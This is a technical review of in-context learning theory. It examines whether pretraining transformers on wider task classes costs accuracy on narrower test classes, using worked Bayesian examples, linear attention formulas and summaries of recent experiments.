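Wakayama and Suzuki summarise an earlier result by Kim and colleagues as showing that, even if the function class in pretraining is wider than the one at inference, "the inference error depends only on ...". They describe their own Theorem 3.3, which bounds the extra error from not knowing a prompt's task family, as the general form of that result.

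A wider pretraining class does not always leave only the test class's difficulty, as a simple counterexample shows. A developer therefore can't assume that pretraining on the widest class available loses nothing on easier tasks. A weaker version of the claim does hold, and its main condition is that the pretraining distribution assigns the test class its own share of probability.

### What the earlier theorem covers

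Kim and colleagues draw pretraining and test tasks from the same distribution, so they have no separate test class. In their result on rougher bases, "wider" describes only what the learner doesn't know about the basis before pretraining, not the variety of the tasks.

On a generous reading, the "class at pretraining" is that space of possible basis functions, and the "class at inference" is the set of combinations of the actual basis functions. The summary then gives the right rate if there are enough pretraining tasks.

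Their theorem implies only a weak bound for narrower test classes. Squared errors cannot be negative, so if a fraction π of the pretraining tasks belongs to some subclass, the model's average error on that subclass is at most its overall average error divided by π. For example, if the overall error is 0.01 and the subclass makes up a tenth of the tasks, the bound is 0.1. This bound shrinks at the rate for the whole class, however easy the subclass is, and it is useless for a subclass with probability zero.

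### A wide prior and a test class with one function

Take the constant observed with noise again, where f(x) = w and each observation has noise of variance 1. Suppose w is drawn from N(0,1) for every pretraining task, while the test class contains only w = 0. The test class has no difficulty, because a predictor that always outputs zero is exactly right and the minimax risk is therefore zero for any n.

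The Bayes predictor for the pretraining distribution outputs S/(n+1), where S is the sum of the observations. When w = 0, S has mean zero and variance n, so the expected squared error is n/(n+1)². After 99 examples this is 0.0099, compared with an average of 0.01 over the pretraining distribution. The error is barely lower on the easier task, and more pretraining on the same distribution would not reduce it.

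The same thing happens with test classes that contain more than one function. Suppose a task is a list of 100 constants, each observed 99 times, and all 100 vary independently in pretraining. At inference, only the first five can differ from zero. A method designed for this test class would average the observations for those five and output zero for the rest, with a total squared error of 5/99, or about 0.05. The Bayes predictor also has a squared error of 0.0099 on each of the other 95 constants. If the first five still follow N(0,1), its total is 0.99, about twenty times as much.

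### Giving the narrow class its own weight

Now change the pretraining distribution so that half the tasks have w = 0 exactly and the other half have w from N(0,1). The Bayes predictor has to judge which family a prompt came from. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds of the wide family against the narrow one are

(1/√(n+1)) × exp[ S² / (2(n+1)) ].

The exponential measures how much better the wide family can fit the data. The factor in front penalizes the family's flexibility, since allowing many values of w leaves less probability for each.

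For a typical prompt with w = 0, in which S lies one standard deviation from zero, the odds at n = 99 are 0.1 × 1.64 = 0.164, so the wide family has about 14 per cent of the posterior weight. The prediction is 0.14 times the prediction under the wide prior alone, and its squared error is about 0.0002.

The average over all prompts with w = 0 is higher, at about 0.0015, because in a few prompts chance pushes S so far from zero that the data look as if they came from a small non-zero constant. When S is three standard deviations from zero, the wide family has 90 per cent of the weight. Even so, the average is less than a sixth of the error under the wide prior alone.

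| Examples n | Average error at w = 0, wide family only | Weight of the wide family in the mixture, typical prompt | Error of the mixture, typical prompt | Average error of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.09 | 33% | 0.0099 | 0.028 |
| 99 | 0.0099 | 14% | 0.0002 | 0.0015 |
| 999 | 0.0010 | 5% | 0.000002 | 0.00006 |

With only the wide family, the error falls in proportion to 1/n. In the mixture, the average error falls roughly as n^(−3/2), apart from a logarithmic factor.

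This improvement comes with higher error on some other tasks. If the true constant is 0.2, the mixture's predictor often predicts values close to zero, and its average error at n = 99 is about 0.020, twice the 0.0099 obtained by the predictor for the wide family alone. Theorem 3.3 allows this because it bounds the average error over each family, not the error on every function.

### Why nested families separate slowly

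The exponential bound in Theorem 3.3 assumes that each new example lowers the log-odds of a wrong family by at least a fixed amount D on average. Two families, one fixed at the constant 0 and the other at 1, meet this assumption. If the true constant is 0, each observation lowers the log-odds of 1 by ½ on average, so after 99 observations the odds of 1 are typically about e^(−49.5), or 3 × 10⁻²².

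The wide normal family is different because it contains the true distribution and learns it. After t observations from w = 0, its prediction for the next one has mean S/(t+1) and variance 1 + 1/(t+1), which makes it very close to the true distribution. The second observation lowers the family's log-odds by 0.12 on average, the tenth by 0.043 and the hundredth by 0.0049. These reductions are about 1/(2t) for large t, so they eventually fall below any fixed positive D. Over n observations they add up to about ½ ln n, so the odds fall only as 1/√n.

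The slow rate applies in only one direction. If the true constant is 1, the narrow family cannot match it, and its odds fall exponentially.

The prior weights also matter much more for nested families than for separated ones. If the narrow family makes up only 1 per cent of pretraining, about nine more examples compensate when the constants are fixed at 0 and 1. When the families are nested, the odds on the wide family have to fall by a further factor of 99, which takes about 99² times as many examples. The prompt would need nearly a million examples to bring the wide family's typical weight back down to 14 per cent.

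Yet the leftover weight adds little error. At n = 99, the wide family's average weight is 16 per cent. Even for functions bounded by 1, the proof of Theorem 3.3 would allow this weight to add about 0.8 to the error, but the actual average error is 0.0015. The wide family keeps this weight only because its predictions are nearly correct. The theorem's conclusion can therefore be roughly right for nested families even though its assumption fails.

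### The linear and series families in Appendix F

Wakayama and Suzuki check their assumption on linear functions and series, using basis functions for the series that are orthogonal to all linear functions. The series function closest to a given linear function is therefore zero, so the gap between the linear function and the wrong family is as large as possible.

The end of the appendix extends the calculation to other bases, where the gap is the mean squared distance between the true function and the closest function in the span of the wrong family's basis. If the series included constant and linear terms, it could reproduce every linear function exactly. The gap would then be zero, and so would the D that the appendix guarantees. The required prompt length would be infinite, because it grows as one over the squared gap.

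This matters for Wakayama and Suzuki's first example, a mixture of linear functions and Hermite polynomials in which the polynomials start at index zero. The first two Hermite polynomials are a constant and a multiple of x, so for a single input the second family contains the first once it has two terms. Theorem 3.3 does not apply to that mixture when the true function is linear, though the Bayes predictor may still do well on it for the reason just given.

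### A simpler guarantee under log loss

The test class needs its own weight under log loss too, but no separation from the other families. If the narrow family has prior weight π, the mixture gives every sequence of outputs at least π times the probability that the narrow family gives it. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds the narrow family's by at most

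ln(1/π),

however long the prompt is. With π = ½, this is 0.69 nats in total, or 0.007 per observation over 99 observations. It makes no difference whether the families overlap.

A predictor that uses only the wide normal family (w = 0) has no such limit. Its total excess loss averages ½ ln(n+1) − n/(2(n+1)), which is 1.8 nats at n = 99 and keeps growing with n. The claim about wider pretraining is thus easiest to defend in the setting of Jeon and colleagues, who measure log loss averaged over the prompt, but even there it depends on the prior weight as well as width.

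### Nested smoothness classes

Smoothness classes are nested, since a function with two derivatives also has one. With Theorem 3.3 alone, a mixture of smoothness levels would be a problem. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by using a different proof.

Their pretraining distribution is a mixture over a finite set of smoothness levels, each with positive weight. For each level, they build random functions from wavelets with independent coefficients. About 2^(kd) wavelets have width 2⁻ᵏ, and for smoothness s their coefficients are typically about 2^(−k(s+d/2)) in size, so a smoother function's coefficients shrink faster as the wavelets get narrower.

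Consider first what would happen without the mixture. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, a prior for smoothness 1 has about √1,000, or 32, coefficients that are typically larger than the noise in their estimates. The Bayes predictor has to estimate all of them from the prompt, and each adds about 1/n to the squared error, whether or not the true function needs it. The total is 0.032, even if the true function is much smoother or zero everywhere. This is the counterexample of the constant again, repeated for 32 coefficients. (These figures ignore constants.)

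The mixture has a separate component for smooth functions, and when the true function is smooth, the rougher components have to lose their weight. Ma and colleagues adapt a theory of Bayesian model selection by Ghosal, Lember and van der Vaart. For nested classes, the theory's central condition is that the rougher components put exponentially little prior probability on functions near the truth. A function drawn from a rough component is close to a smooth one only if all 32 of its coefficients are small at once, which is extremely unlikely.

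In the running example, again ignoring constants, the probability of drawing a function near one of smoothness 2 is about e^(−32) under the rough component and e^(−10) under the smooth one, so the odds of the rough component are about e^(−22), or 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The normal family in the earlier mixture had only one unnecessary parameter, so its odds fell as 1/√n. With ten unnecessary parameters, they would fall as n^(−5), and in smoothness classes the number of unnecessary parameters grows with n.

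Components at least as smooth as the truth do not have to satisfy this condition, because they are simple enough that keeping them doesn't slow the rate.

The Bayes predictor's expected squared error is at most a constant times n^(−2s/(2s+d)) for every true function in the class with smoothness s, which is stronger than a bound on the average over the class. Ma and colleagues then show that a sufficiently large transformer with enough pretraining reaches the same rate for any test distribution whose chi-squared divergence from that component's prior stays below a fixed limit. In the running example, the same model has an error of order 0.01 on tasks with smoothness 2 and 0.032 on tasks with smoothness 1.

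Of these theories, this one comes closest to the original claim. But the theorem does not specify how large the model must be or how many tasks it needs, and the constant may depend on the mixture weights, so a rare component could still need long prompts.

Ma and colleagues also prove that no predictor can improve on the rate for these test distributions, even if it is designed with full knowledge of the test distribution. Its average error is at least of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), provided that no task is more than a constant factor likelier under the test distribution than under the component's prior. They point out that the usual minimax lower bound would not show this, because it concerns the hardest function in the class, whereas the error here is averaged over tasks.

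### Difficulty that no amount of pretraining removes

The claim also involves a lower bound, which is whether error as large as the test class's difficulty always remains. Seo and Kim prove that this much error can remain for any number of pretraining tasks.

The argument uses a task distribution that is easy to learn but whose tasks are hard to solve. A simplified version, with d = 2, s = 2 and n = 1,000, divides the input space into ten cells and puts a bump of height 0.1 in each. A separate fair coin flip decides whether each bump points up or down, which gives 1,024 possible tasks. With enough pretraining, a model can learn the position and shape of every bump and the complete list of tasks.

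A new task has ten new coin flips, and pretraining contains no information about them. About 100 of the prompt's examples fall in each cell. With noise of variance 1, their average has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the bump. If the bumps are roughly flat, even the best guess of a bump's direction is wrong about one time in six, and a wrong guess is off by 0.2. The squared error is therefore of order 0.01, the minimax rate for this class.

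Seo and Kim place such bumps on every curved surface in their model at once. In their proof, the learner may use all the pretraining data and may even know the hard distribution exactly, leaving only the new task's function unknown.

They warn that a particular task distribution may be easier than this worst case. If every task is the zero function, a model that always outputs zero has no error, even if the class also contains very hard functions. The minimax risk of the test class therefore describes the remaining error only when the test tasks are about as hard as the hardest in the class. The bounded-density condition in the lower bound of Ma and colleagues serves a similar purpose by excluding a test distribution with only one function.

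### Experiments on mixtures and nested classes

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained transformers on mixtures of function classes, including dense linear functions and sparse ones, in which most weights are zero. Every sparse linear function also belongs to the dense class. A transformer trained on both classes predicted each nearly as well as a transformer trained on that class alone. The calculation with two families of constants would suggest this result, because the sparse functions had their own share of the pretraining data.

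Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) studied nesting directly in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. Some of their tasks are Markov chains, sequences in which the next symbol depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. A chain that depends on one earlier symbol is a special case of a chain that depends on three, so a prompt from the simpler kind fits both. Their transformers' predictions consistently matched the simpler explanation when it was sufficient, both for these chains and for linear regression.

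They explain this with the same trade-off between fit and flexibility as in the formula for the posterior odds. With an alphabet of two symbols, a chain that depends on one earlier symbol has two probabilities to learn, and a chain that depends on three has eight. Each of the six extra probabilities multiplies the odds of the more complex chain by about 1/√n, where n is the number of symbols seen. After 100 symbols, those odds are roughly one in a million, ignoring constants.

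Ma and colleagues tested nested smoothness levels with a 24-layer transformer. Their tasks were single-index functions of five inputs, with smoothness s of 2, 2.5, 3 or 4, prompts of 30 examples and very little noise. Across 100,000 test functions, the error fell as smoothness increased, and its logarithm was nearly linear in 2s/(2s+1), as the theory predicts for functions of one direction. This supports the theory only partially, because the prompt length was fixed and smoother functions can be easier even for a method that doesn't adapt. Varying the prompt length at each smoothness level would test the rates more directly.

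The linear and tanh families of Wakayama and Suzuki do not test nesting, since they have only the zero function in common.

A trained transformer can also miss a benefit that the Bayes predictor has. Wakayama and Suzuki kept the average Bayes gap below 0.01 in their main experiment, but an average of 0.01 could mean a gap of 0.02 on a family that makes up half the tasks. In the example with constants, a gap of 0.02 would be more than ten times the Bayes predictor's error of 0.0015 on the narrow family, and twice the error that the wide prior alone would leave. The easier the test class, the more accurate pretraining has to be for the class's difficulty to dominate the error.

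### When the claim holds

The summary by Wakayama and Suzuki is too strong as a general statement. A model pretrained on a wider class can approach a specialist's error on the test class if pretraining gives that class its own weight, the prompt is long enough to identify it, and the pretrained model is close to the Bayes predictor. Different theories support different parts of this claim.

| Theory | What is wider in pretraining | Conditions | Error that remains |
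|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The space of possible basis functions | Pretraining and test tasks share a distribution, and there are enough tasks to learn the basis | Order n^(−2s/(2s+d)), up to a logarithm |
| Wakayama and Suzuki | A mixture of J task families | The test family has its own weight, and every example favours it over each other family by a fixed average amount | At most the test family's minimax risk, an exponentially small term and the Bayes gap |
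| Ma and colleagues | A mixture of nested smoothness classes | The test class has its own weight, rougher classes rarely produce functions near the truth, the test distribution is not too far from the prior, and the model and T are large enough | Order n^(−2s/(2s+d)) |
| Seo and Kim | Nothing, since pretraining and test tasks share a distribution | The task distribution is the hardest one for the class | At least the order of the minimax risk, for any T |

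## When pretraining and test tasks differ in structure

Pretraining on a wide class of tasks adds little error on a test class if a share of the pretraining tasks is reserved for that class. Otherwise, widening the pretraining class can raise the test error, and so can drawing more tasks from the same pretraining distribution. Part of this extra error shrinks as prompts get longer. The rest remains at any prompt length because the test tasks vary in directions that never occurred in pretraining.

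### An exact formula for mismatched tasks

Letey and colleagues extend the linear attention theory of Lu and colleagues to tasks whose weights vary more in some directions than in others. They draw a pool of K pretraining tasks from one normal distribution and the test tasks from another, and the two distributions have separate covariance matrices. As before, κ is K/d, t is T/d² and ρ is the variance of the label noise.

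Let v be the variance of the pretraining weights in some direction and u the variance of the test weights in the same direction, with both averaging 1 over the d directions. The formula is simplest for a very large pool, more than d² pretraining prompts, and prompts of the same length in pretraining and at inference. The error on new tasks is then the sum of

alignment part = average of u × [ (q/(v+q))² + (E/t)/(v+q) ]

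scalar part = ρ + q × average of [ (v/(v+q))² + (E/t)/(v+q) ],

where q = (1+ρ)d/n and E is the error on the pretraining tasks.

The first term in each bracket arises because linear attention multiplies its estimate in each direction by v/(v+q). This shrinkage removes a share q/(v+q) of the true signal, and squaring that share and multiplying by u gives the resulting squared error. The estimate also contains sampling noise, whose variance the shrinkage reduces from q to q(v/(v+q))². The terms with E/t come from the finite number of pretraining prompts and vanish as T grows.

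The test distribution affects the scalar part only through its total variance. The directions that matter at inference affect only the alignment part, which Letey and colleagues use as their measure of misalignment. Its bracket is largest where v is small, so the measure is high when test tasks vary mostly in directions that were rare in pretraining. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering for T > d² and check it numerically for fewer prompts. For smaller pools, they use random matrix theory to account for how much information K sampled tasks provide about v.

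### When more tasks raise the error

In one of their examples, v decreases in equal steps from about 2 in the strongest direction to almost 0 in the weakest. There are 120 directions, with n = 2d, T = 4d² and ρ = 0.01. The formula gives these errors for three test distributions with the same total variance:

| Test tasks | Very small pool | Unlimited pool |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as pretraining | 1.02 | 0.41 |
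| Strongest direction only | 1.02 | 0.33 |
| Weakest direction only | 1.02 | 1.39 |

With more tasks, the model becomes much better at the tasks that are common in pretraining. In the weakest direction, however, it becomes worse than always predicting zero, which would give an error of 1.01.

The scalar part explains the increase. A model pretrained on a tiny pool of tasks uses few directions, so little noise reaches its predictions. As the pool grows, the model uses more directions, and each adds noise. Letey, Lu and Pehlevan, in *Pretrain–Test Task Alignment Model for In-Context Learning by Linear Attention*, point out that the scalar part is larger for an unlimited pool than for a very small one, whatever the test tasks are. Here it rises from 0.01 to 0.25, so more tasks help only if the alignment part falls by more than 0.24.

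The table also shows that, for a fixed pretraining distribution and T > d², the error is lowest when all the test variance lies in the strongest pretraining direction, rather than when the test distribution matches the pretraining distribution.

Letey and colleagues then tested the measure on a two-layer transformer with softmax attention, using 20 input dimensions and 40 examples per prompt. They kept the pretraining covariance fixed and varied the test covariance. The rank correlation between their measure and the transformer's error was 0.99, averaged over several pool sizes. The correlation was 0.96 for a simpler measure, which divides each test variance by the pretraining variance and ignores the finite pool and prompt length, and 0.39 for centered kernel alignment, a standard similarity score for matrices.

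These correlations show that the measure can rank test distributions by difficulty for this small transformer, but not whether it predicts the size of the error. The simpler measure ranks the distributions almost as well.

### Narrow pretraining when tasks are scarce

Letey and colleagues find that concentrating pretraining in strong directions, where test tasks are easier, helps when the pool of pretraining tasks is small. In their example, the variance of the test tasks in direction i follows a power law, proportional to i^(−0.9), for i from 1 to 100. With few pretraining tasks, a steeper power law in pretraining gives a lower test error than the same power law does. This advantage weakens as the pool grows, and too steep a power law increases the error.

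A case with only two kinds of direction shows why. Suppose the test weights have variance 1.6 in half of the directions and 0.4 in the other half. There is no label noise, and both the prompts and their number are unlimited, so only the size of the pool matters. Applying the formula of Letey and colleagues to three pretraining distributions gives:

| Pretraining variances | K = 0.25d | K = 0.5d | K = 0.75d | K > d |
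|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 0.4 (matched) | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 (wider) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 (narrower) | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With d = 100 and a pool of 50 tasks, linear attention can use only the 50 dimensions that the tasks span. If all the tasks lie in the strong half, they span it, and the model loses only the weak half's signal, which is 0.2 of the total variance of 1. A matched pool covers some strong and some weak directions, so the model loses a third of the strong signal and two thirds of the weak, or 0.4 in total. A pool with equal variances covers more of the weak directions and less of the strong ones, so the model loses even more.

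The narrow distribution stops improving at K = 0.5d, because tasks from the strong half carry no information about the other half. The matched distribution overtakes it at about K = 0.72d. A developer who can use only a few distinct tasks might therefore do best to choose them from the most important part of the test distribution, and to broaden the choice when more tasks are available.

### Extra error that longer prompts remove

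With unlimited tasks and prompts, the advantage of a narrower distribution disappears. For a given total variance, the error in the formula is lowest when v equals u in every direction, so any mismatch raises it. The size of the increase in the long run depends on whether pretraining covered the test directions at all. The next table compares pretraining on half of the directions (variances 2 and 0) with pretraining on all of them (variances 1 and 1), again without label noise.

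| Pretraining tasks | Test tasks | n = 2d | n = 20d | Unlimited n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the directions | The same half | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0 |
| All directions | Half the directions | 0.33 | 0.048 | 0 |
| All directions | All directions | 0.33 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Half the directions | All directions | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Widening pretraining from half the directions to all of them raises the error on the narrow test class from 0.20 to 0.33 at n = 2d. As with the list of 100 constants, the wide model does not benefit from the test tasks being simpler. Longer prompts remove this error, but not the error in the last row, where the model does not use the prompt's information about the missing half of the directions.

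For linear attention, prompts have to be longer in pretraining as well as at inference. Lengthening the prompt only at inference reduces just the scalar part of the error, because the model still shrinks its estimates by the amount it learned for short prompts. In the second row, 0.11 of the 0.33 would remain however long the test prompt was. The Bayes predictor avoids this problem because it gives the prior less weight as examples accumulate.

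*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* bounds how quickly this happens for very general kinds of task. In Theorem 2 of that October 2025 paper, the true task is w\* and the prior has density π(w\*) there. After n examples, the average distance between the true task and a task drawn from the posterior is at most of order

[ln(1/π(w\*)) + ln n]/n.

The distance is a per-example Rényi divergence, which measures how differently two tasks generate data. A task that was rare in pretraining has a small π(w\*) and needs a longer prompt, but the logarithm keeps the increase moderate.

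Heavy-tailed priors make extreme tasks less rare, which reduces ln(1/π) for those tasks. For a constant w\* = 10, ln(1/π) is 50.9 under a normal prior with variance 1 and 9.7 under a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. For a less extreme constant of 1.5, the normal prior gives a slightly lower value, 2.0 compared with 2.8.

However, a heavy-tailed prior takes more pretraining tasks to learn. Theorem 1 bounds the gap between a model's pretraining loss and its expected loss on new tasks from the same distribution. With a new task for each prompt, the bound shrinks as 1/√T, but it includes a factor that depends on how many moments of the prior are finite. For a guarantee that holds with 99 per cent probability after 1,000 tasks, this factor is 10 for a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and 1.7 for one with ten. The bound also grows when the examples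 within a prompt depend strongly on each other.

The two theorems suggest a trade-off, which the paper presents as fundamental, but they do not prove that one must exist because both are upper bounds. The first theorem concerns trained models, while the second concerns the exact Bayes predictor. The first also assumes that the models' predictions do not react too strongly to any one example and that the data have light tails once the task is known.

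The experiments give more direct support. The researchers trained transformers on linear regression with 64 examples per prompt, using Student-t priors with equal variance but different tails, then shifted the centre of the test distribution away from that of pretraining. With unlimited pretraining tasks, the prior with the lightest tails gave the lowest error for small shifts, and the one with the heaviest tails did so for large shifts. With few pretraining tasks, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage. The pattern for unlimited tasks also held for predicting the next step of a randomly fluctuating process that returns to its mean.

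Another experiment used processes with long memory. Reducing the number of tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on unshifted tasks when the dependence on the past was strong, but hardly changed it when the dependence was weak.

### Directions missing from pretraining

The paper notes that the error no longer vanishes with longer prompts when the prior assigns zero density to the true task and all tasks near it. With linear attention, however, the error can still vanish. Kwon and colleagues show that this depends on whether the test task lies in the span of the pretraining tasks.

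In their model, each pretraining task's weight vector comes from one of J low-dimensional subspaces, chosen at random. If there are two subspaces at right angles, a test subspace can lie at any angle between them, so that its tasks have zero density in pretraining. Theorem 1 states that linear attention's error on these tasks still falls to the label noise σ² as the pretraining and inference prompts become very long. Theorem 2 extends this to more than two subspaces.

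Linear attention learns only the average variation of the tasks in each direction. That average is the same whether each task combines both subspaces or uses just one, so when every task uses just one, the model never learns that combinations don't occur.

Their Theorem 3 tilts the test subspace out of the span by an angle θ. If the span has r dimensions, the error with very long prompts is

r sin²θ + σ².

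The total variance of the true outputs is r, so the model fails to capture a fraction sin²θ of it. With r = 10, the extra error is 2.5 at 30 degrees and 10 at 90 degrees, where the model captures none of the variance.

The theorem requires the pretraining variance in the missing directions to be exactly zero. Kwon and colleagues start with a small variance ε in every direction and take it to zero before letting the prompts grow long. If the prompts grew long first, the error would fall to σ² for every test direction. So a rare direction differs from a missing one only when prompts are long enough. For a direction with 1 per cent of the average pretraining variance, Letey and colleagues' formula implies that linear attention loses 69 per cent of the signal in that direction at n = 20d and less than 1 per cent at n = 1,000d.

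Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on noiseless tasks from two five-dimensional subspaces of a 20-dimensional space, with 150 examples per prompt. The model's error approached zero for test subspaces at every angle between the two. Outside the span of the two training subspaces, the error levelled off near the value in Theorem 3.

GPT-2's success inside the span is more surprising than linear attention's, because a larger transformer could learn that each pretraining task uses only one subspace. The Bayes predictor for this mixture assumes this. Given a long prompt with slightly noisy labels from a task halfway between the subspaces, it would use only one of them and lose half of the signal. GPT-2 did better on new tasks by departing from the Bayes predictor, as did the transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on large task pools.

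The same pattern held for cosine functions and Hermite polynomials. A model trained on multiples of a single basis function did worse as the test function differed more from that function. Training on multiples of three basis functions, one at a time, was enough for low error on combinations of all three.

Kwon and colleagues call the failure outside the span a fundamental limitation of in-context learning. Their tests on two architectures and a few function classes are not enough to establish that, although Goddard and colleagues cite similar failures on linear tasks orthogonal to the pretraining tasks.

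### How far transformers generalise

Covering the span is not always enough for a full transformer. Goddard and colleagues trained ten-layer transformers on weight vectors of length 1 from their spherical caps, using ten dimensions, 50 examples per prompt and a new task each time. They tested the models on weight vectors in narrow bands at increasing angles from the cap's centre. Even a small cap spans all ten dimensions, yet models trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees did well only inside or near the cap. From about 120 degrees up, the error was low over the whole sphere. With label noise of variance 0.25, this transition came at about 135 degrees.

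A cap of 90 degrees, or half the sphere, separates the two theories most clearly. The coordinates of w and −w have the same squares and products, so the averages of these over a half-sphere are the same as over the whole sphere. Linear attention in the simplified form above learns only these averages, so it would do equally well on both halves, but the transformers did not.

Above the transition, the models did much better than the Bayes predictor for the cap. That predictor is limited to tasks inside the cap, so after pretraining on a 120-degree cap, a test task at 175 degrees is at least 55 degrees from every task in the cap. With a long prompt, the predictor's squared error would be about 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

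The transition stayed near 120 degrees across input dimensions as low as three, and with two or three layers. It also occurred in a classification task and in regression on small neural networks, though not always at the same angle.

They also varied the number of pretraining tasks along with the width of the cap, across 480 models. With too few tasks, the models failed even on new tasks from inside the cap. With more tasks but a narrow cap, they succeeded inside the cap and failed outside it. They succeeded over the whole sphere only when the cap was wide and there were many tasks.

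As in the linear theory, widening the cap reduced the models' advantage on their own tasks. With short prompts, models trained on caps of up to about 90 degrees had lower error on these tasks than ordinary least squares, which assumes nothing about where the weights lie. Models trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. With long prompts, the model trained on the narrowest cap, 15 degrees, had higher error than least squares.

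All these test tasks were linear functions. When the type of function changes, a wider range of weights may not help at all. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* trained separate GPT-2 models on linear functions, quadratic functions and small neural networks, then tested each on the other types. With enough examples, each model's error came close to that of the best function of the type it was trained on, fitted to the prompt by gradient descent. The models trained on linear and quadratic functions also had an error peak when the number of examples equalled the input dimension, which is typical of least-squares fits.

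More context cannot remove this kind of error. For example, if y = x² and x is standard normal, the best function of the form wx is zero, because x² and x are uncorrelated. Its mean squared error is the average of x⁴, which is 3, no matter how many examples the context contains.

Pretraining on several types of function gives the model more ways to fit a new one. The same researchers trained a model on all three types and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and square roots. On each, its error was comparable to the best specialised model's. This supports broad pretraining when the type of test function is unknown, but the model still seemed limited to the functions it had learned.

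They also tested Llama-3-8B on an artificial task in which a random linear rule assigned words to ten labels. Its accuracy stayed close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt already included the query word with its label, so it only had to look up the answer. A GPT-2 model trained on the task learned to solve it, which suggests that Llama's difficulty came from its pretraining data rather than the task itself.

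## Whether trained models reach the limit set by their task pool

Transformers trained on a fixed pool of tasks often do much better on new tasks than dMMSE, because they don't fully minimise the pretraining loss. The pool therefore determines the error of a fully optimised model, but a real model's error also depends on its architecture and training. Researchers disagree about why models generalise this way and whether the ability lasts.

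### Learning a pool's statistics in order

The pool containing only the constants −1 and +1 shows how a partly trained model can generalise to new constants. For this pool, dMMSE outputs tanh(S), where S is the sum of the n observations. Suppose a model has so far learned only to output a multiple of S. The best multiple is S/(n+1), which depends on the pool only through its mean of 0 and variance of 1. N(0,1) has the same mean and variance, and S/(n+1) is its Bayes prediction, so the model can handle new constants drawn from N(0,1) after training on only two.

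| Predictor, n = 9 | Squared error on the pool | Squared error at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| S/(n+1) | 0.1 | 0.093 |
| tanh(S) | 0.004 | 0.31 |

Further training on the pool changes the straight line to tanh(S). This nearly eliminates the error on the pool's tasks but more than triples the error at 0.5.

Turnbull and Simon find the same pattern in linear regression. They study kernel regression, which predicts the output for a prompt from the outputs of similar training prompts, using a fixed measure of similarity. It can learn only simple functions of the prompt from a few training prompts, but can learn more complicated ones as the number of prompts grows. On a pool of linear tasks, it learns these functions in the following order.

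1. The model applies the pool's mean task to the query.
2. It estimates the current task from the products yᵢxᵢ and applies this estimate to the query, which approximates ridge regression.
3. It adds products of several such estimates, with coefficients that depend on the pool's higher-order statistics.

The relevant statistics are cumulants. The first two are the mean and covariance, the third measures skewness, and the fourth, often called kurtosis, measures how heavy the tails are compared with a normal distribution. Unlike a normal distribution, a finite pool has nonzero cumulants beyond the second, and a model that learns them can start to recognise individual tasks.

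In Turnbull and Simon's main example, d = 5, n = 7 and K = 16. The error on the pool's tasks falls steadily to that of dMMSE. The error on new tasks falls close to that of ridge regression by the end of the second stage, then rises to that of dMMSE. The kernel experiments matched the theory but only covered up to 50,000 prompts. The final rise appears later, on a theoretical curve that extends to 10¹² prompts. Turnbull and Simon did observe a rise in a network with a fixed random first layer, trained on eight tasks in four dimensions, where it began after roughly ten million prompts.

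The approximation to ridge regression is rough when prompts are short. The second stage recovers a fraction n/(n+d+1) of the task, which is 0.64 when d = 8 and n = 16.

### The number of tasks or the shape of the pool

Raventós and colleagues attributed generalisation to the number of tasks. But the number of tasks in a random pool, K, also affects the pool's shape, because its higher cumulants typically shrink as 1/√K. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves these cumulants, which leaves less to learn in the third stage.

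To separate the two, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on pools of 256 tasks, with d = 8, n = 16 and σ² = 0.25. Every pool had a mean of exactly zero and the same variance in every direction. One pool contained ordinary random tasks. The others contained each task together with its opposite, which removes skewness. Turnbull and Simon then adjusted the tasks in these pools to reduce the fourth cumulant either to 30 per cent of its starting value or almost to zero.

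All the models initially approached ridge regression. The model trained on the random pool began to memorise first, followed by the one whose pool had a reduced fourth cumulant. The model whose pool had almost no fourth cumulant was still generalising when training ended after 19 million prompts.

The shape of the pool affects when a transformer memorises, even at fixed K. Turnbull and Simon conclude that what matters is "how Gaussian the training tasks are, not how many there are". The experiment supports the first part of this conclusion but not the second, because they never varied K. The random pool also differed from the others in skewness, so comparing the two symmetric pools gives better evidence about kurtosis.

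In another experiment, they found that a well-chosen pool can be small. They trained a network with fixed random features on four tasks in three dimensions, placed at the corners of a regular tetrahedron so that the mean was zero and the variance equal in all directions. With 96 examples per prompt, the network reached low error on new tasks. It had not memorised the four tasks after about 800 million prompts, though Turnbull and Simon expect that it eventually would.

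If their account also holds for larger pools, the threshold that Raventós and colleagues observed may only be the pool size above which memorisation takes longer than the experiment. Above the threshold, extra prompts would then move a model closer to ridge regression because the model is still in the second stage.

### In-context learning that fades

The idea that in-context learning can be temporary predates this theory. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label a handwritten character after seeing eight labelled examples. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could copy the label from a matching example or memorise each class's label. To test for copying, they relabelled the classes at random. Accuracy on this test rose and later declined, while the training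 loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

More classes slowed the decline, and a penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it. Deeper models were no less prone to it. These models memorised labels rather than regression tasks, but the later studies found the same change with finite task pools.

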